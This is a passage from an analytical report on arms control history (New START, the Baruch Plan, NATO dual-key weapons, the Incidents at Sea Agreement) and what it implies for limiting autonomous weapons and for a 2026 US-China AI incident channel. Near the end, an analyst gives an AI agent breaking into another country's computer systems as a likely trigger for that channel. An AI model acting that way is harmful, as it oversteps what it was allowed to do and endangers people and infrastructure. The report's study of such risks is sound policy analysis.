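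*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds the same pattern among nuclear agreements. The strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of treaty has had no known major failures, though successful cheating would leave no record. Weaker predecessors had significant failures. Strong verification is also uncommon. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. It says states created most of the independent inspection systems from the 1970s to the 1990s, and it describes a "Great Expiry" after that.

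Rivals need some way to see violations, but they do not always need inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had no provision for verification, probably because its members could watch each other building battleships.

### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010 and extended in 2021, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each could also inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped those visits in 2020, and the invasion of Ukraine caused further disruption. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) says that Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data in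 2023.

WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* notes that both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, and that the United States never accused Russia of exceeding them. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told WHEE that American intelligence could tell on its own whether Russia was keeping its promises. The limits seem to have held for years without inspectors, probably because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and few enough to monitor by satellite. Satellites could not check a drone's settings.

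New START lapsed mainly because the United States objected to its scope, not because of verification problems. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, and President Trump at first called this a "good idea". The State Department official Thomas DiNanno later said that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate" while China was building up its forces. He also objected that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Fox News cites estimates that the United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads and that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

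Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported in February that American and Russian negotiators had agreed to quickly start talks on a successor to New START. Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), there were still no negotiations in December.

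On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but there was no basis for saying formal talks would begin soon, the state agency Sputnik reported. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Neither the Arms Control Association nor the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* mentions such a commitment in its account of the declaration.

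The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a modest step in which China might voluntarily accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills every launcher it has. The Council warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification. If three governments that already count each other's missiles from space cannot agree to start talks, they are unlikely to let each other inspect their drone software soon. But the obstacle in 2026 has been disagreement over who should take part and on what terms, which a change of government or of Chinese policy could remove.

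### Where autonomous weapons fall

The table shows how autonomous weapons rate on each of Scharre and Lamberth's factors, based on evidence from the wars since 2019 and the Geneva talks. The ratings are judgements, and another analyst might rate some factors differently.

| Factor | Autonomous weapons | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High against missiles and wherever the enemy jams radio links | Submarines |
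| Horror | High for machines that hunt people, low for guns that stop missiles | Blinding lasers, but only for machines that hunt people |
| Clarity of the line | Low, since one submunition can fall inside or outside the CCW experts' wording, depending on how an officer uses it | Bombing of cities |
| Ability to obey in war | Low if obeying requires a radio link | Submarines |
| Ability to see what a rival does | Low for software, higher for where weapons are and how they move | Biological weapons for software, missile defences for location |
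| States needed | Many for cheap drones, two or three for systems that threaten nuclear forces | Land mines for drones, missile defences for nuclear forces |

Based on these ratings, a ban on all autonomous weapons is very unlikely to hold. Limits on particular weapons or uses could do better, and the precedents suggest which ones.

The ban on blinding lasers worked because it ruled out one purpose and left the technology alone. A ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons would be similar, since most nuclear-armed states say they do not want machines to make that decision. Banning autonomous weapons that target people is harder. Russian and Ukrainian drones hunt soldiers every day, and a pilot who has lost the video link has no equally good substitute for automatic guidance. Armies gave up blinding lasers because they could achieve nearly the same effect in another way. They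 lost little by accepting that ban, which is a good reason to agree with Crootof that it is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons.

A rule that a person must approve every attack looks more like the submarine rules. An army might follow it for years in peacetime and for the first weeks of a war. Once the enemy started jamming, each commander would have to choose between a drone that obeys the rule and one that hits its target. British merchant captains made the submarine rules dangerous to follow by ramming submarines, and jamming would similarly put an army that followed this rule at a disadvantage. The rule could collapse even if neither army were unusually ruthless. Fibre-optic cables would reduce the disadvantage, but only within their range.

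One lesson of the INF Treaty may be to ban what inspectors can see instead of what worries people most. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of states that fear swarms of small drones made to kill people. Inspectors can't tell by looking whether a drone has autonomous software, so the states could ban all small armed drones or limit a weapon's size, endurance or payload. These rules would be easier to check, but they would also take away remotely piloted weapons, which Ukraine could hardly accept while most of its strikes involve drones.

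The ABM Treaty is the most useful precedent for preventing unwanted war, because both sides accepted limits on missile defenses to protect their own ability to retaliate. Two nuclear rivals might likewise both gain from keeping uncrewed ships and aircraft away from areas where the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers operate. Patell and Guest note that the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war, so states do sometimes value a rival's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

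A limit on how uncrewed vessels behave could be checked without access to their software. A navy can watch how close the other side's ships come, and it would see at the next encounter if an update had changed their behaviour. Underwater vehicles would be the hardest to watch and perhaps the most important, since submarines carry the nuclear forces most likely to survive a first strike. A third power could also undo the arrangement, as concern about North Korean and Iranian missiles did to the ABM Treaty. A limit that bound the United States and Russia but left out China might not last long.

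### How much weight the record can bear

Scharre and Lamberth have six factors, which would combine in 64 ways if each could only be high or low, so the 44 attempts cannot cover every combination. The attempts are also not independent of each other. Modern bans on chemical and biological weapons drew on a very old taboo against poison, and the SALT agreements of the 1970s made New START easier to reach. Comparing the attempts therefore gives less independent evidence than their number suggests.

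The results also depend on how each limit is classified. Only three of the 44 entries, those on submarines, land mines in 1980 and incendiary weapons, are classed as rules for using a weapon that states kept. The first two failed and the third had mixed results. The rule against bombing undefended cities also failed, but it is classed as a ban, although it left armies free to bomb everything else. The paper also argues that simple bans do better than complicated rules, yet the treaties on mines and cluster munitions have complicated exceptions in their definitions. Australia, for example, made sure that the cluster munitions treaty would not cover its artillery shells that release two anti-tank submunitions. Diplomats could similarly announce a ban on autonomous weapons that exempts ships' guns.

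Researchers usually judge a weapon's military value in hindsight, but armies in 1915 did not know that gas would prove indecisive. Hindsight also creates a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers call a weapon dispensable because armies gave it up, they cannot use its low value to explain why armies did so. The outcome of a limit can also change. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth rated the series of American and Russian limits that ended with New START a success, but warned that China's build-up could complicate further cuts.

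A more serious doubt is that states may agree only to limits they would have observed anyway. The study rates just six of the 44 attempts as outright failures, but the successes include bans on weapons on the moon and in Antarctica and on nuclear weapons on the seabed. By the study's own account, bans in new places have succeeded only where weapons would have had little military value.

The restraint over gas in the Second World War is a better test, because the armies had the weapon and some reason to use it. The 1925 ban on gas set a clear limit, but fear of retaliation seems to have kept armies to it more than law did. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that they would stop obeying the ban if an enemy broke it.

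Fear of retaliation in kind would restrain autonomous weapons less well than it restrained gas. If one army let its drones choose their own targets, the other might be able to do the same within hours by changing a setting. But soldiers could see a cloud of gas, whereas they often could not tell whether a person had chosen them as a target. Both sides also expected to be worse off if they all used gas, while under heavy jamming each side may expect autonomy to help it even if the other side has it too.

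### Norms, experts and accidents

Some of the lessons from nuclear weapons are more hopeful. Maas argued in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) that norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can get arms control started.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons supports his point about norms. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, but there are only nine. Nuclear weapons are also very hard to build, which Scharre and Lamberth think explains much of the treaty's success. A 1987 export agreement on missiles and drones has worked less well as drones have spread. Autonomous drones are far easier to make than nuclear weapons, so technical difficulty would do less to support a norm against them.

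Experts might help most with the problem that has held up the diplomats in Geneva, finding a clear line that rivals can observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes a recent version of this argument and cites Emanuel Adler's 1992 study of how specialists developed and spread the idea of nuclear arms control. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, finds value in comparing AI with nuclear arms control but acknowledges that some experts see the comparison as an irrelevant distraction from problems that have no precedent.

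The history of gas weapons suggests that a norm can grow out of a failed ban, though slowly. States banned gas shells in 1899, broke the ban in 1915, banned the use of gas in 1925 and banned its possession in 1993. The major military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, often without result. The failure to agree on a binding mandate in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what states will accept in 2050. But the norm against gas grew stronger after soldiers had suffered from it, and states may have no comparable time to learn if the harm comes from a single clash between nuclear powers.

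Maas also argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, in Perrow's sense, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If he is right, a war could start by accident even if every state signed and obeyed a rule requiring human control. Human control did not prevent German crews from bombing London by mistake in August 1940, though they were under orders to attack only military targets.

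## Shared control and crisis agreements since 1946

In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority run every atomic plant that could help make a weapon. This was probably the boldest offer of shared control that a major power has made to a rival, and it failed within the year. Rivals later rejected much smaller offers. Allies accepted some shared control, while rivals often agreed on rules of conduct that left each state in control of its own weapons. Most proposals for governing autonomous weapons are modeled on those rules.

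### The Baruch Plan

The plan began with consultants to the State Department, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who thought inspection alone could not prevent an arms race. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and operate the dangerous plants. It would spread the plants among many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows that the consultants believed this could work.

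Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it stricter. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He argued that punishment had to be swift because the bomb "does not wait upon debate", and he thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. He wanted to remove a point at which a government could block action, for much the same reason that a ship's officers switch a gun to automatic.

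Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| American bombs | Disposed of once the control system works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Run by the international authority | Left to each state |
| Checks | The authority's own staff | A committee under the Security Council |
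| Punishment | Set by treaty, with no veto | Set by each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. Baruch's plan started with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building any. Both sides argued most about the formal veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe think was probably worthless, since the only real penalty for a great power was war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were already privately calling Baruch's no-veto clause "unrealistic".

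On 31 December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office.

Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe list other possible motives for his changes to the plan, including wanting to look like its author, to protect private business and to limit the risk if the Soviet Union cheated. But they do think that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

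Soviet motives were no purer. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), which draws on Stalin's files, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, after an adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any control. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

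If Gromyko was right, a sincere American offer would have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The case therefore cannot show which obstacle would have mattered most between less hostile governments. It does show that a plan can look fair when complete and still be unacceptable because of the order of its steps. That order would be harder to settle for autonomous weapons, because the authority proposed in 1946 could have taken charge of uranium, and software has no equivalent raw material.

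### Sharing a shield and sharing warnings

In October 1986, at a summit in Reykjavik, President Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. He thought sharing it would keep it from threatening the Soviet second-strike capability. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said he could not take the idea seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. The summit broke down over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine the programme to laboratories for ten years.

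Reagan seems to have meant the offer, but it was not credible because the shield did not exist and a later president, who would have had to do the sharing, could have changed his mind. Sharing a working shield would also have been dangerous, because an enemy who knew how it worked could learn how to defeat it. The same is true of target-recognition software. President Trump made no comparable offer on AI in September 2026. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, he said the United States was far ahead of China and that a country in the lead is not willing to share.

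Sharing warnings should have been easier than sharing control of weapons, since a rival's false alarm endangers both countries. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Over the New Year of 2000, amid fears that computers would mishandle the date, Russian and American officers monitored launch data together in Colorado. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing such data.

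The Joint Data Exchange Center, which the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up in Moscow to share warnings of missile launches, never opened. The two governments argued about taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents, and relations then worsened over other matters. The centre would not have given either side any say over the other's weapons, so fear of losing control is a poor explanation for its failure. But the disputes arose from putting one country's staff and equipment on the other's soil, which an exchange between an office in each country avoids.

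### Two keys in one alliance

NATO members have accepted more shared control. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. Firing one required a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. The United States still keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries, whose pilots would drop some of them in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and nobody can use them without the American president's permission.

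A dual-key nuclear weapon can be fired only if both governments agree. These arrangements gave the United States bases near the Soviet Union and gave its allies a stake in weapons they did not own. The United States and its allies feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other, so a partner's bad faith would have been damaging but was unlikely.

In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews drawn from several NATO countries. An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew to try out the idea. The sailors managed to run the ship together, but their governments could not agree on who would decide to fire the fleet's missiles. The United States intended to keep its veto, so the allies would have helped pay for missiles they could not use without American consent. France opposed the fleet, Britain was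 unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to any West German role. President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964.

The alliance shared the power to stop a weapon but not the power to use one. Requiring a second government's key also adds delay. That could be acceptable when deciding to launch a swarm of drones, but two governments could not approve each shot once the swarm was fighting.

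### Agreements that leave control at home

Rivals have had more success with agreements that require only communication and considerate conduct. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The next year the two governments set up the hotline, which at first used teleprinters. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship.

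A 1971 agreement required each superpower to guard against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to warn the other at once about an unexplained nuclear incident or unidentified objects on its warning systems that might create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, each staffed by its own country's officials, to send routine notices such as plans for missile tests. The centres have stayed in use even when relations were very bad. In November 2024 Russia sent a notice through them about 30 minutes before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine.

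A government loses little if its rival breaks such an agreement. If Russia had sent no notice in 2024, the United States would have been no worse off than without the agreement. If the Soviet Union had cheated on the Baruch Plan, however, it could have become the only country with the bomb. Both rivals and allies have accepted arrangements whose violation they could survive. The Moscow warning centre fits this pattern poorly, because a violation there would also have done little harm. Low risk therefore seems to be necessary for agreement but not sufficient.

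### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement works

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed, cut in front of and pointed their guns at each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The navies wanted this to stop, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires captains to stay well clear of the other side's ships and out of its formations. They must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Ships use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so captains must use their judgement. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, and officers from both sides review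 the year's cases at a meeting. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, but the injured party has seen what happened, and each navy can discipline its own captains without a public quarrel.

Tom Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Soviet ships were still shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s. Michael Horowitz is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writing that the agreement lowered the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". The size of the effect cannot be determined from the evidence, because relations between the superpowers improved in the same years, which may have made captains less aggressive anyway, and there was no similar pair of navies without an agreement for comparison.

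China and the United States signed an agreement on maritime consultation in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and dangerous encounters have continued since. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) suggests that they continue because China wants American forces to see operations near its coast as risky, which may keep them away. If so, rules that make encounters safer would remove a risk that China finds useful. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies both wanted fewer collisions, and their agreement gave them a way to act on that.

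### Adapting the rules to machines

In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, since rivals can observe how a vehicle behaves. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, a Chinese officer, had already argued in 2020 for similar measures, including on military AI, but specialists had done little work on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore the idea. One participant in the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

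The proposals differ in when they would take effect, which matters if a clash lasts seconds.

| Proposal | When it takes effect | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for how vehicles behave | Before and during an encounter | How the vehicle moves |
| A signal showing the operating mode | During an encounter, if machines read it | The signal, but not whether it is true |
| Keep-out zones | Before an encounter | Position, except for vehicles that are hard to detect |
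| No attacks on nuclear command | Before a weapon leaves | Whether an attack happened |
| An incident channel | After the first shots | Whether anyone answers |

A hotline message might take ten minutes to draft, send, translate and read. If two swarms exchange fire every two seconds, they can complete 300 exchanges in that time. (The worked examples in this section use illustrative figures.) Only measures that people have set in advance, in the software or in where the vehicles are placed, can affect such a fight.

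Existing rules have large gaps for uncrewed vessels. The 2014 agreement between China and the United States appears to leave out uncrewed warships. Its rule against shining lasers at the other side's personnel does not cover blinding the sensors of a vessel with nobody aboard. Breaking Defense notes that some older rules require things a machine cannot provide, such as a lookout on duty at all times. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later.

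The Incidents at Sea Agreement also covers only crewed aircraft. Shugart notes that the Russian fighter that hit an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken the agreement if the drone had been crewed. In his CNAS report, he doubts that wider rules would have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them. Extending the rules to machines could therefore reduce misunderstandings but would do little about deliberate harassment.

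Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a state could announce that its uncrewed vehicles will fire back if attacked but never fire first. If every navy followed this rule, a fight would start only if a machine mistook something harmless for an attack. With a thousand encounters a day and one such mistake in every 100,000 encounters, a mistaken shot would occur about every 100 days.

A clash in which uncrewed vehicles answer every attack will not end by itself, but one in which they answer only half will soon die out. An agreement could therefore do more good by limiting replies than by banning first shots. Owners might accept losing some cheap uncrewed machines without replying. But Shugart's report lists the rules vehicles follow when attacked among the things a rival cannot readily verify, and a navy that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat too.

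### Signals and distance

Vehicles could use paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show whether they are operating autonomously. Other machines could read a broadcast within milliseconds, so broadcasting is one of the few measures that could work during a fast engagement. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state may not want to send a true signal and that the other side may not understand it. A navy might, for example, mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous to scare others away from it. Operators have misunderstood the modes of their own weapons, and outsiders know much less about them.

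A third problem is that signals can fail or be misread, as happened before the shootdowns of the British Tornado and the Iranian airliner. If software treats silence as hostile, a missing or wrong signal can make an attack more likely than it would be with no signaling system.

A signal for loss of control may be more promising. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and Shugart proposes an equivalent for uncrewed vehicles that have "gone rogue". A state would have good reason to send it, because its rival might otherwise think the vehicle was following orders. The rival might still suspect a trick, especially if the vehicle were armed and approaching its fleet.

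Keep-out zones do not depend on honesty in the same way. They also give people time, though how much depends on the weapon. To guarantee ten minutes, rivals would have to stay about 17 miles apart if their drones fly at 100 miles an hour, and 100 miles apart, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, if their missiles fly at 600. Zones could therefore slow a clash between short-range drones in waters too narrow to keep missile-armed ships far enough apart.

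Off-limits zones would help most in places that states dispute, but Horowitz and Scharre warn that a government may see staying out of such a place as weakening its claim to it. Shugart suggests that, during a crisis, either side could instead announce areas where its uncrewed vehicles would carry no weapons.

Rules of this kind have had some effect on land. China and India have agreements that restrict forces along their disputed border. In 2020 their soldiers fought there with fists and clubs, and several died. CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths, because the troops did not use firearms. The two governments had agreed on this restraint years before, so no officer had to negotiate it during the fight. Some Indian observers say both sides have since violated the agreements regularly.

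### Sparing nuclear command

Some specialists propose that states should promise not to attack each other's nuclear command posts, warning radars and the satellites that serve them. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian nuclear warning radar at Armavir. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia did not treat the attack as the start of a nuclear strike, but Russia might have judged an American attack on the same radar very differently.

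A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. The two countries promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement does not cover command posts. In May 2025 India struck the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

A promise like this suits fast weapons better than most promises do, because engineers can load forbidden locations into the software before a war, leaving the weapon no judgement to make about them. But someone has to keep the list correct, and the strike on the school in Minab happened partly because a database was years out of date. States would also have to reveal where their command posts are, which they will not do for posts that depend on secrecy to survive. And many radars and satellites also serve conventional forces, so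 an enemy that spared them would fight at a disadvantage.

Horowitz and Scharre propose two further limits, a ban on machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves and a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard reusable uncrewed vehicles. The first would change little for most nuclear-armed states, which already promise it, but a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a system like Perimeter. States could accept the second ban more easily before they deploy such vehicles, but rivals could not readily check whether an uncrewed submarine carried a nuclear weapon.

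### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Five days later, after Trump met Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI, which was to meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither government explained what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

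Most of the examples experts discuss have little to do with weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely trigger for using such a channel is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold and find technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident that affects nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

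Extending the channel to military systems would be simpler in one respect, because a navy usually knows which drones are its own. It is less certain that China would answer. After the 2001 collision, American officials struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The CNAS report argues that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, which makes them least available when they would be most useful. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), argues for building a habit of talking before a crisis.

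A warning can help when the machines are slow enough for it to arrive first. As Russian drones approached Poland in September 2025, Belarus told the Polish armed forces that some were heading their way, and Poland's most senior general said the information was useful.

In a clash between swarms, a message from one government to the other would arrive after the shooting, though perhaps before either had ordered a larger attack. The sender could explain that the first shots were a malfunction, but a government that had planned the attack would probably send the same message.
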